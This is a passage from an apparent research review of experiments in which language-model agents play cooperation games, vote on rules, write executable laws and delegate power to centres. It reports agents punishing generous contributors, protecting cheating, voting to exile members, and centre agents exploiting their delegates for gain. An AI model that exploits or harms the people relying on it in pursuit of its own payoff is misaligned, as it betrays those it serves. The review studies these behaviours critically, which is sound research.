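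Teo tested six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 and concluded that each reasons to a fixed depth, which depends on the model's size and the kind of game. In the public goods game, the agents did not lower their contributions over the rounds as people do. Even when told it was the final round, the largest model nearly always contributed its usual amount. Punishment can deter only agents that change their behaviour after a penalty or because they expect one, so a fixed depth of reasoning would help to explain why punishment had so little effect.

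| Model size (billions of parameters) | Change in final contribution when agents can punish | Extra punishment for each extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Among people, the same option raised the final contribution by about 12 tokens. Among the agents, it produced no increase at any model size, and at three of the six sizes high contributors were clearly punished more than low ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, each extra token an agent contributed drew about 0.6 more points of punishment. Each point removes three tokens, so the agent lost nearly two tokens to punishment, on top of the 0.6 it loses in this game by contributing a token.

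Revenge does not explain why the agents punished high contributors, although people who punish cooperators often do so in revenge for earlier punishment. At two of the three model sizes, high contributors received more punishment even in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge, and agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish others. Changing the word "punishment" to "fee" or "deduction" made no consistent difference. Teo treats the targeting of high contributors as a tentative result, because it varied with the wording and reversed in the largest model, which punished low contributors more. The program also counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

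Punishment can go wrong in a different way when agents can discuss it. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) gave seven GPT-4 agents a version of Axelrod's norms game. Each agent either takes a test honestly, for about 50 points, or cheats and gets about 30 more. The program reveals who cheated, and the agents then take turns speaking. A speaker can give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. Each agent's prompt includes ratings of its boldness and vengefulness on a scale from 1 to 7.

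The ten runs with agents who scored high on both traits varied widely. In two, nobody punished. In two others, when an honest agent punished a cheat, another cheat retaliated against the punisher. In two runs where almost everyone cheated, the agents punished those who had punished cheating, because they judged that this disturbed the order of the group.

Horiguchi and colleagues call this a metanorm. It is a norm about punishing, but Axelrod's metanorm obliges agents to punish those who let a cheat go, while this one protected cheating. The payoffs may explain why. In Axelrod's game a cheat takes a point from each of the other agents, but the payoffs that Horiguchi and colleagues list include no such loss. If all seven agents cheat, each gains about 30 points and no one is worse off, so an agent that punishes cheating only does harm.

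The experimenters supplied the agents' traits, the detection of cheats and the size of the penalties. The agents decided through conversation which conduct deserved punishment. They contributed more this way than by picking a group, but they did not arrive at the rule the experimenters were looking for.

### Strategies that agents write or receive

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents play a donor game using strategies they write themselves. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair can give the other any part of its units, and the recipient gets twice the amount given. No two agents meet again, so a donor can benefit from a gift only if it leads other agents to be generous later. Donors see how the recipient has recently behaved.

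After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the process continues for ten generations. Donations rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those running GPT-4o, while runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies a run happened to start with.

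The game contains a sanction from the outset, since a donor can refuse to give to an agent that has been selfish. This sanction saves the punisher units, so it avoids the usual reason for leaving punishment to others. According to standard theory, giving only to agents with a good record keeps out free-riders if

*q* × *b* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, *b* is the benefit of a gift and *c* its cost. Here the benefit is twice the cost, so donors need to know the record more than half the time.

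A second-order problem remains. When everyone gives, agents that give to anybody can spread by chance and let free-riders back in, as plain cooperators do in the imitation models. A rule that distinguishes donors who refuse selfish agents from donors who refuse generous ones avoids this. The Claude agents moved toward such a rule over the generations, as their strategies took more account of how a recipient had treated others and how those others had behaved.

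When Vallinder and Hughes gave agents the option to spend units on punishing others, the Claude agents used it sparingly and did somewhat better than without it. Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources, and GPT-4o agents gained nothing. The agents created the rules about whom to help and whom to punish, but the experimenters supplied the public records, the punishment option, the goal of ending with as many units as possible, and the rule that selected the richest agents.

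Another experiment leaves much less to the agents, although it also describes an evolution of cooperation. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight agents eat out in groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the expensive meal counts as defection, because the others pay for most of it. The prompt assigns each agent one of four strategies:

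- The easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- The cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes defectors.
- The moralist also punishes those who fail to punish.
- The reluctant cooperator defects until someone punishes it, and cooperates from then on.

After each meal, an agent compares its results with another agent's and may switch to that agent's strategy. The same formula as in the imitation models determines whether it switches. The language model, Llama-3-70B, followed its assigned strategy without error, so it mainly turned a description of that strategy into a meal order and a scolding.

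Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each. In two of them, they let the language model decide how much punishment should take from its target and from the punisher, the only institutional choice it was given. Reluctant cooperators then took over the population, in one case by the second meal, probably because the penalties were too mild. In the other four, punishment took three or six times as much from the target as from the punisher, and the reluctant cooperators disappeared. These results roughly match the predictions of the older mathematical models, which is unsurprising because the experimenters supplied the strategies, the rule for copying and, in four of the simulations, the penalties.

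### Finding the authority that others heed

In the joining experiment, an agent can decide by comparing the two groups. When authorities compete, it must also consider which one other agents follow, because a ruling matters only if they act on it. Sarkar and colleagues built their orchard experiment around this problem. At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit the community should harvest. The preprogrammed agents criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. The newcomer, which runs on GPT-4, is told only to be a good citizen.

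Some newcomers have an extra component called the normative module. Before the newcomer acts, the module prompts the language model to predict whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to the chieftains whose announcements match the community's reactions, and less to the rest. For example, if each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, four mismatches would reduce it to one-sixteenth.

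In the first test, the community ignored the only chieftain, picked a different fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. The newcomer with the module still often obeyed the chieftain when there was one other agent, but almost stopped when there were five. An ordinary newcomer went on obeying despite the criticism. In the second test, there were several chieftains, and the community followed one of them. The newcomer with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting. The ordinary newcomer often failed to settle on that fruit, especially when there were few other agents to criticise its choices.

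The result is useful for designers because it shows that an agent may defer to whoever sounds official unless something directs its attention to what others do. The evidence comes from three repetitions of each setting, and the criticism was only verbal, so it took nothing from the newcomer. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model why anyone would enforce the rulings. The newcomer's choice also has a correct answer, unlike the choice between two groups.

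### What a choice from a menu can show

Giving agents a choice of arrangements can show which one they prefer and whether their preference changes when the arrangements do. The Llama agents chose the sanctioning group whether punishment was strong or weak, so their choice reflects the group's description more than a judgement about enforcement.

The order in which a prompt lists the options can also affect a model's choice. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, although the rules and payoffs stayed the same. The prompt in the joining experiment listed the group without sanctions first, so part of the difference between models could reflect how they respond to the order of the options. No one has yet ruled this out by repeating the experiment with the order reversed.

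*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) offers three tests that help distinguish a norm from a habit the agents already had. Agents in the group should come to behave more alike. This shared behaviour should break down when agents can no longer reward or punish one another, unless they have come to follow it without enforcement. And groups that start under similar conditions should be able to settle on different outcomes, since a norm is partly arbitrary.

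The Llama agents' choice of group meets only the first of these conditions so far. Nobody ran the game without sanctions, and the GPT-4o-mini agents were generous even outside the sanctioning group, which suggests that language-model agents may cooperate without sanctions. All five Llama runs ended with nearly every agent in the same group. On this evidence, the preference probably came from the model's training, which may have included accounts of such experiments, rather than from the agents' interactions.

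Anagnou and Salge also point out that in these games the experimenters decide what the agents can gain or lose. An agent that negotiates purchases for a company isn't scored in tokens, and its reasons to punish a dishonest partner might be quite different.

Above all, an experiment with a fixed set of options cannot show whether agents would have thought of an institution outside that set. The agents in the joining experiment might have preferred a shared fund, a judge or a limit on punishment, but they could not propose any of these. Even the Claude agents in the donor game, which wrote elaborate rules about whom to punish, could pay to punish only because the experimenters had added that option.

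## Language-model agents writing and voting on their own rules

Some researchers let language-model agents write their own rules and vote on them, to see what agents propose without a list of preset options. The experiments vary considerably in what happens after the vote. Agents may be free to ignore the rule, they may have to punish offenders themselves, or the software may apply the rule to everyone.

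### Agreements without enforcement

Much of this work starts from GovSim, a commons game in which agents can discuss rules but cannot enforce them. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents fish for 12 months in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, the program reveals every catch, and the agents then talk freely. The remaining fish double at the end of the month, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. The agents can therefore take a total of 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean river water but keep the same arithmetic.

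No agent can fine or exclude another, so an agreement to catch 10 tons lasts only as long as everyone keeps it. More than half of the 15 models exhausted the resource within two months on average. GPT-4o did best, but its groups sustained the resource for the full year in only 8 of 15 runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

Piatti and colleagues also tested how well an agreement holds when a newcomer arrives. They ran four GPT-4o agents together for three months, then added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. Survival fell to 5 of 15 runs. The original agents could only use persuasion, and in some runs they talked the newcomer into catching less.

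Better arithmetic alone does not seem to solve the problem. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven newer models under a similar protocol. Some, including o4-mini, answered questions about sustainable catches almost perfectly but still ran out of fish sooner than others.

### A voted norm with peer punishment

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave agents a formal way to adopt a norm and a way to punish those who broke it, but did not tell them the payoff rules. In most such games, the prompt explains what each action earns, so a model may recall a good strategy from its training text. In this game, the agents know that they must eat a certain amount of fish each day and will die if their payoff becomes negative, but they have to learn from experience how their fishing affects the lake.

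Ten agents share a lake that holds up to 300 fish. A round has four steps:

1. Each agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1. Its catch is proportional to that effort and to the number of fish in the lake.
2. Each agent sees what others did and earned, and may name one agent to punish, which reduces that agent's payoff.
3. Each agent revises its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community, both in ordinary language.
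4. The agents vote on the proposals, and the program puts the winning text into everyone's prompt for the next round.

Gupta and colleagues first ran a version with simple programmed agents, which copied the strategies of richer agents using the same formula as the imitation models. The language-model agents instead read how well others did and draw their own conclusions, which Gupta and colleagues also call social learning.

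The lake grows three times as fast in the "rich" setting as in the "harsh" one. Growth peaks when the lake is half full, at 15 fish a round in the harsh setting and 45 in the rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per agent. Agents start with either an altruistic strategy, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible. Each condition had 10 trials of up to 50 rounds. A trial ended when the lake collapsed or an agent starved, so a group could also fail by fishing too little.

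| Model | Harsh setting | Rich setting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasted longer with altruistic starts | Often close to the 50-round limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Lasted longer with altruistic starts | About 30 rounds, whatever the start |
| Four smaller models | Collapsed early, whatever the start | Often lasted longer with selfish starts; altruistic groups sometimes starved |

In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model. In the harsh setting, only GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B differed significantly from each other, and with 10 trials per condition, the other differences may be due to chance. The norms that agents proposed in the rich setting may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 did well. In the published examples, its agents had settled on an effort of 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o's agents took until round 30 to come down from 1.0 to 0.6.

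Voting seems to have helped more than social learning. In a test with three models, groups that voted without social learning lasted 27.1 rounds on average. Groups with social learning but no vote lasted 17.6, and groups with neither lasted 16.2. Groups with both lasted about 23 rounds, judging from the overall average of 21.0. The benefit of voting varied by model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups using the other two models averaged 32.3.

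The effect of punishment is less clear. When Gupta and colleagues switched it off in round 15 among the programmed agents, cooperation declined rapidly, but they did not repeat this test with language models. There, the norm may have worked because agents punished those who ignored it, or merely because its text appeared in every prompt. In the paper's list of parameters, punishers also lose no payoff when they punish. If the language-model runs used that setting, the second-order free-rider problem did not arise.

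The agents wrote the norms and judged who had broken them, while the experimenters supplied the vote and the punishment. The game could not carry out some of the proposals. In round 40, for example, one DeepSeek-R1 norm required each villager to put a share of its earnings into a common pool, a step towards a central fund, but the game had no pool and no way to hand over fish.

### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

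Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules that agents voted for with rules that an outside search found. Groups of six agents, all running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, played under one of three conditions. Some groups had no rules. Others started with none, but every ten rounds each member could propose up to two changes, which the group adopted or rejected by majority vote without debate. The remaining groups received a fixed set of rules.

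The finished rules came from a method developed by Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. A language model rewrites a set of rules, a simulation scores the result, and the model then rewrites the higher-scoring sets. In their own experiment, this search produced rules that scored 0.556, compared with 0.332 for a set that Claude Opus 4.5 designed in one attempt and 0.249 for a set based on being helpful, harmless and honest.

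The comparison used three games. In a public goods game, each agent has 10 tokens a round, the multiplier is 1.5, and a token spent on punishment takes three from its target. The second game has teams gather building materials on a grid, and the third has agents trade goods. In all three, a program called the Overseer removes the worst performer every ten rounds. The score is

0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict.

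| Game | No rules | Rules by vote | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building on a grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

Each figure is an average of ten runs. The search clearly did better than voting in the first two games, but the differences in trading are small enough to be due to chance.

The search produced three short rules for the public goods game. Agents must contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they will do so, and, if anyone gave less, "punish that player with one token". The best of the voting groups instead set a minimum contribution and added that "shortfalls are deducted to meet the minimum", but the software had no central enforcer to make the deductions. Other groups assigned such work to the Overseer, which only removes the worst performer.

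Even so, the voting groups in the public goods game did significantly better than groups without rules, so agents probably followed some of the rules they had written. The voting groups' rules also worked better than the search's rules when Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 0.75, which made a token put into the pot worth less to the whole group than a token kept. The search's rules still required agents to contribute everything, and those groups scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 for groups without rules and 0.536 for voting groups.

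### Are groups reluctant to punish their own members?

Niranjani and colleagues report that no deliberating group proposed costly peer punishment. They attribute this to a self-governing group's reluctance to legislate sanctions on its own members, which does not affect an outside search. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because 29 of the 30 groups adopted some penalty for members. The groups accepted penalties but did not ask members to impose them on one another.

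A simpler explanation is that the prompts differed. The language model that ran the search for the public goods game received the scoring formula and a full description of the punishment action, including its effect and what the punisher loses by using it. The standard prompt for proposing rules includes none of this information. Its instructions are to look for unhelpful rules, gaps and reasons why members are being eliminated. The agents had seen the punishment action while playing, but they were not reminded of it when they wrote the rules. A fairer test would list the same actions in both prompts.

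The figure of 30 groups also overstates the evidence, because ten of those groups played the trading game, which has no action for punishing anyone. The published breakdown covers only adopted rules, so it doesn't show whether a member proposed peer punishment and lost the vote.

It is doubtful, too, that punishment explains why the search's rules did better. Agents spent no tokens on punishment in any run of the public goods game, with or without a rule that told them to. The scores suggest that they simply obeyed the instruction to contribute everything. If they always do so, productivity comes to 0.75, because four of the six agents leave the game at intervals and stop earning. One-third of the agents survive, so the score is

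0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.333 = 0.475.

Groups with the search's rules averaged 0.472. The threat of punishment may have helped make the agents comply, but agents that obey a direct instruction to contribute 10 tokens do not need a deterrent. Rerunning the game without the punishment rule would show whether the threat made a difference, but Niranjani and colleagues did not try this.

### Written, peer-enforced and executed rules

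The "automatic" penalties that nobody applied show how much a rule's effect depends on how it is enforced. Suppose a group limits each agent's catch to 10 tons of fish, and one agent catches 15. If the rule is only written down, the agent keeps all 15. If peers enforce it, the agent keeps all 15 unless another agent notices and decides to punish it. If the software enforces it, the software can take back the extra 5 tons at once, whatever the other agents do.

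| Job | Written rule | Peer-enforced rule | Executed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding guilt | Each agent, with no consequences | Each agent | The program |
| Punishing | Nobody | Any agent that is willing | The program |
| Paying for enforcement | Nobody | The punisher | Whoever runs the program |
| Example | The "automatic" penalties | The norms in Gupta and colleagues' lake | A catch limit written as a program |

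The wording of a rule doesn't reliably show which column it belongs in. The voting groups wrote their rules as though the software would execute them, but it only copied them into the prompt. A platform can also execute rules written in ordinary language if something interprets them. In *Law in Silico* (2025), for example, one language-model module determines whether an agent has broken the law and another sets the penalty, so both judgment and enforcement are central.

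### Laws that run as programs

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had agents write laws as short Python programs, so the laws needed no interpretation. In this version of the lake, called GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents fish and then discuss what rules they need. Each may propose a law. The system tries the law on a copy of the game and returns it for correction if it breaks the game's limits. The agents then vote, usually after reading a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the system runs the law at the start of every later round until the group repeals or amends it.

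A law can limit catches, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. An agent that exceeds its limit loses the excess, unless the group has voted for a milder penalty. No agent has to report or punish the offence.

Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each in three settings. A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Members whom the group had removed by law did not count as starved.

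| Setting | Sustainable catch once the lake settles | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight supply | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

(In the middle setting, five agents can survive if they save enough from the early rounds, when the lake is larger.)

Under abundance, laws raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 of 40 runs to 30 of 40. On its own, this difference would be fairly unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.035), but the evidence is weak after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (*p* = 0.21). The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

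Groups without laws could still talk and agree on limits, as in the original GovSim, so the result under abundance is the closest these experiments come to directly comparing spoken agreements with executed laws. The comparison is inexact because groups with laws also drafted, tested and voted on them, and these extra steps may have led the agents to think harder about the lake. To isolate the effect of execution, an experimenter would have to let a second set of groups draft and pass the same kind of laws without running them.

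### Laws that agents draft and then reject

Under fatal scarcity, the late-game catch of 28 units feeds exactly four agents, so removing one member early would solve the shortage. In that setting, agents made 118 proposals that would have immediately removed at least one named member, but only 2 won a vote. By contrast, about a third of proposed catch limits passed.

Many of these proposals were harsher than necessary, since 91 of the 118 would have removed two or more members at once. Agents voted for laws that would remove them 6 per cent of the time, and for laws that would spare them 18 per cent of the time. Only one of the 40 runs with laws succeeded, after a law removed four of the five agents, including its author. The law passed by three votes to two, and all three votes for it came from agents it removed.

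Rehm then took one law from these runs and changed only when it would remove a member. Voters approved it 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named a member who would go immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in some future crisis. Two-thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it. Hiding the name mattered less than delaying the removal. In a follow-up where the ballot gave only the number of members affected, an immediate removal passed just 15 per cent of the time.

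These results support a narrower version of the reluctance that Niranjani and colleagues describe. The agents were willing to propose measures against members and to pass general limits backed by automatic penalties, but they resisted measures with an immediate victim. This resistance may not extend to punishing offenders, because the agents that these laws removed had usually done nothing wrong. When Rehm told voters that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning, neither of which the proposed law provided, approval for removing another agent fell by 28 points. Telling them that the removed agent would die lowered approval by only 10 points. A fair test of reluctance to punish would have agents vote on punishing a proven offender.

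Changing the resources or the way agents decided made success under fatal scarcity more common. Starting the treasury with 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, mostly by letting groups feed everyone. The late-game shortfall is 7 units a round, so even 12 such rounds would use only 84 units. Turning on extended reasoning also raised the rate to 27.5 per cent, but all 11 successful groups had removed members. Letting a single agent pass laws without a vote raised it to 15 per cent, which could be chance. The experimenter, not the other agents, gave that agent its power.

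### The platform as central enforcer

The agents in GovSim-SelfGovern write their own laws, but Rehm supplied the central enforcer, a platform that measures every catch, applies every penalty and carries out every removal. The platform also limits what the laws can do. The agents could exile members only because membership was on the list of things a law may change, and they couldn't create resources or set a catch limit low enough to starve a member. They still have far more freedom than agents that choose between two groups.

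As under the regulator and the tax planner, the agents don't have to give up anything to enforce the rules, so they have no second-order free-rider problem. But the system runs a law's code as written, even when the code doesn't do what its author intended. The law that removed four agents was presented as a fair lottery, but its code ranked members by how long they had been in the game. All five had been there from the start, so their order in the list determined who stayed. Another group passed a law to help poor members from the treasury, but its author forgot to deduct the payments, so the platform cancelled them whenever the law took effect. The mistake hadn't shown up in the trial run because nobody was poor at the time.

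All the agents must also trust the same platform. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, where one operator runs both the agents and the rules, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) points out that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may not share an operator. An operator could also cheat, a possibility that GovSim-SelfGovern excludes by design. Its agents cannot replace the platform that enforces their laws, although they can repeal any law they have passed.

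## Language-model agents handing power to a centre and taking it back

Unlike Rehm's agents, those in *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) choose who holds power over them and can later withdraw. An agent may stay independent, hand control of its affairs to another agent, or offer to lead a group. Members of a group share its running costs, but the leader, or centre, can exploit them. The centre does not punish norm violations, so the study is about delegating power in general, and applying it to enforcement requires a further inference.

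### The smallest group worth joining

Every group pays a fixed cost *κ* per round, which its *m* members, including the centre, split equally. An independent agent counts as a group of one and pays the whole cost. A delegate, meaning any member except the centre, also loses *ℓ* per round because another agent now makes its decisions. Joining an honest centre is therefore worthwhile if

*κ*/*m* + *ℓ* ≤ *κ*, or equivalently *m* ≥ *κ* / (*κ* − *ℓ*).

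Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set *κ* to 1 and *ℓ* to 0.6. The limit is then 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, so the smallest group worth joining has three members. A delegate in a group of two loses 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, more than it would lose alone. It loses 0.93 in a group of three and 0.63 in a group of thirty.

### The largest group that can restrain its centre

A centre can exploit any of its delegates by taking *d* = 0.4 from it each round. An exploited delegate loses 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 on top of its share of the fixed cost, so it is worse off than an independent agent, whatever the size of the group. It cannot leave immediately because membership lasts for an epoch of *L* = 5 rounds.

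In the theory, the delegate leaves at the end of the epoch with probability *α* and is not replaced. If it leaves, the centre's share of the fixed cost rises from *κ*/*m* to *κ*/(*m* − 1), an increase of *κ* / [*m*(*m* − 1)]. This is a sixth of a unit in a group of three but one forty-second in a group of seven. As the group grows, the centre therefore loses less when a member leaves, although the group becomes more attractive to its members.

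After each round the game continues with probability *δ* = 0.99, so a payoff two rounds ahead counts for 0.99² of its value. Exploiting one delegate for a whole epoch is worth

0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) = 1.96.

If the delegate is certain to leave, the centre's extra cost starts five rounds later and lasts for the rest of the game. It comes to

(0.99⁵ + 0.99⁶ + …) / [*m*(*m* − 1)] = 95.1 / [*m*(*m* − 1)].

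| Group size | Honest centre: delegate's cost per round | Centre's gain from exploiting one delegate | Centre's loss if that delegate leaves for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

Honesty pays up to a size of seven, and exploitation pays from eight upwards. In general, the threat of leaving restrains the centre if

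*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ<sup>L</sup>* / [*d*(1 − *δ<sup>L</sup>*)],

and the right-hand side is 48.5 here. Exploiting several delegates at once doesn't get around the limit, because each further departure raises the centre's share by more than the one before.

Thirty agents therefore need at least five centres for all of them to belong to groups of this kind, since four groups of seven hold only 28. They can have at most ten, each with three members. Any such arrangement is polycentric. But the result only shows which arrangements are possible, and agents may not find one or stick to it.

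The largest group that can restrain its centre shrinks as members must stay longer, from 16 members with epochs of one round to three with epochs of 20 rounds. Longer commitments helped the mediator that Ivanov and colleagues trained to serve its members, but they make a selfish centre harder to restrain. The limit on group size would also fall from seven to five if exploited delegates left only half the time.

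### Ten runs with thirty agents

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Five runs began with a randomly chosen agent in charge of all the others. The other five began with independent agents, any of which could volunteer to lead. Every run lasted 20 epochs, or 100 rounds.

Between epochs, exploited delegates must leave their centre. Centres then decide whether to continue, and the remaining delegates decide whether to stay. Free agents may volunteer to lead, and the program picks one volunteer at random as a new centre. The other free agents join a centre or act alone. Agents can see the size of every group but not whom other centres have exploited, and they cannot talk to one another.

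The prompts call exploitation "alternative treatment" but list its payoffs in full. They also instruct each agent to maximise its own payoff, so a centre that exploits its delegates is pursuing the goal it was given.

| Outcome | One centre at the start | Independent agents at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
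| Delegates' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Every run became polycentric at some point. The rules allow only one centre in the first epoch of a run, so at most 190 of the 200 epochs could be polycentric, and 117 were. The groups did not last. Agents moved towards large groups to save on costs, centres exploited them, the victims left, and new groups formed around other centres. Some groups grew to 14 members, twice the theoretical limit, before they broke up.

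"Polycentric" is also a generous label, because an epoch qualifies if at least two groups have three to seven members, whatever the other agents are doing. Agents spent less than a third of their time in groups of that size, and a group's size does not show whether its centre behaved honestly.

Each agent that joins a group saves 1 in fixed costs and loses 0.6 in control, a net gain of 0.4 per round. A centre can take exactly that amount by exploiting the agent. An honest centre would keep 36 per cent of the gains in a group of seven and 83 per cent in a group of three, because it gives up no control. The centres' actual share was higher than either figure. In the runs that began with one centre, it exceeded 100 per cent, so delegates as a whole would have done better alone.

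Delegates lost out in four of those five runs but gained a little in all five runs that began with independent agents. Part of the difference may come from the first epoch, when a single centre had 29 delegates who had not chosen to join it. With five runs of each kind, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

The researchers also gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the same decisions as the Luna agents, with the same information and history. Both models volunteered to lead in more than 96 per cent of cases, but Sol chose to exploit at least one more delegate in 41.8 per cent of 1,988 decisions, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna. Sol's rate was higher both in groups small enough for the threat of leaving to work in theory (31.5 against 20.8 per cent) and in larger ones (44 against 28 per cent). Sol's answers did not affect the runs, so the comparison doesn't show how a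 population of Sol agents would develop.

### Why leaving did not restrain the centres

Exploited delegates always left, but the threat of leaving still failed because the theory assumes that an empty place stays empty. In a group of seven, the place would have to stay empty for about 200 rounds before the centre lost more than it had gained, and the runs lasted only 100. Even in a group of three, where each member matters far more, it would take 14 rounds, or almost three epochs. If a newcomer fills the place after one epoch, the centre of a group of seven loses 0.11, compared with its gain of 1.96.

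Centres could easily find new members. A delegate that left one centre could join another, so centres that exploited their members gained delegates who had left other such centres. Free agents knew how a centre had behaved only if they had belonged to its group. Former members could also return, because before each later choice of group there was an even chance that the program would lift the ban on rejoining a former centre. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues added this rule because permanent bans alone could have broken up the groups, but it also meant that a centre lost less when a member left.

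In the 440 cases where Sol would have exploited a delegate and Luna did not, an automated analysis of themes in the two models' explanations gave the prospect of replacing or retaining members a weight of 64.5 per cent for Sol and 15 per cent for Luna. Luna's explanations focused on the higher costs that would follow a departure. The explanations may not show what caused the decisions, but Sol's expectation was closer to how the game worked.

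A joint walkout would be a much stronger threat. If all six delegates left a group of seven because the centre had exploited one of them, the centre's cost would rise by 6/7 per round, 36 times the increase when one leaves. Three rounds without members would then cancel the gain. But the delegates would first have to learn of the exploitation, which the rules reveal only to the victim and the centre. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's theory solve a similar problem with a public source of rulings, from which they learn when to boycott.

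### From sharing costs to punishing offenders

The model could be read as a theory of enforcement. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention monitoring systems as one cost a group might share. The loss of control could stand for giving up the right to punish, and exploitation for fines that the enforcer keeps. On this reading, several small enforcers would be easier to restrain than one large one.

The simulations do not test this inference, because they contain no norm and no offenders. Enforcement often benefits agents who don't pay for it, but the simulations leave out these second-order free-riders, because the program collects every member's share of the cost and outsiders get nothing from a group they have not joined. Agents would need three things to create a central enforcer. The design gives them a way to pay the centre and a way to withdraw, but no right to punish that they could hand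 over.

Other experiments give the centre different powers and offer different ways to remove it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave a manager the power to punish. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) let agents elect a leader who could only propose a policy. In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), agents robbed one another until they submitted to a single ruler, unlike in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, where the ruler held power from the start.

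| Experiment | The office and its powers | Who holds the office | Power to punish | How members take power back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Supplied | Chosen, among volunteers drawn by lot | No | By leaving after an epoch |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Supplied | Supplied or chosen by vote, depending on the version | Yes | By vote every five rounds, if there are elections |
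| Faulkner and colleagues | Supplied | Chosen by vote in the main version | No | By vote every cycle |
| Dai and colleagues | Supplied | Chosen, as agents submit one by one | Only according to the prompt | Not at all |
| *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* | Supplied | Supplied | No | Not at all |

The agents did not create the office in any of these experiments. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' agents had the most influence over its form, since their choices determined how many centres there were and how large each group became.

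### A manager who can punish

Seyedin and colleagues use a public goods game with five players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. The manager sees what each player contributed, while the others see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to ten tokens on punishment, and each token spent takes three from the target. It has a similar budget for rewards. These tokens come out of the manager's own earnings, so like a peer punisher it has a reason to spend sparingly.

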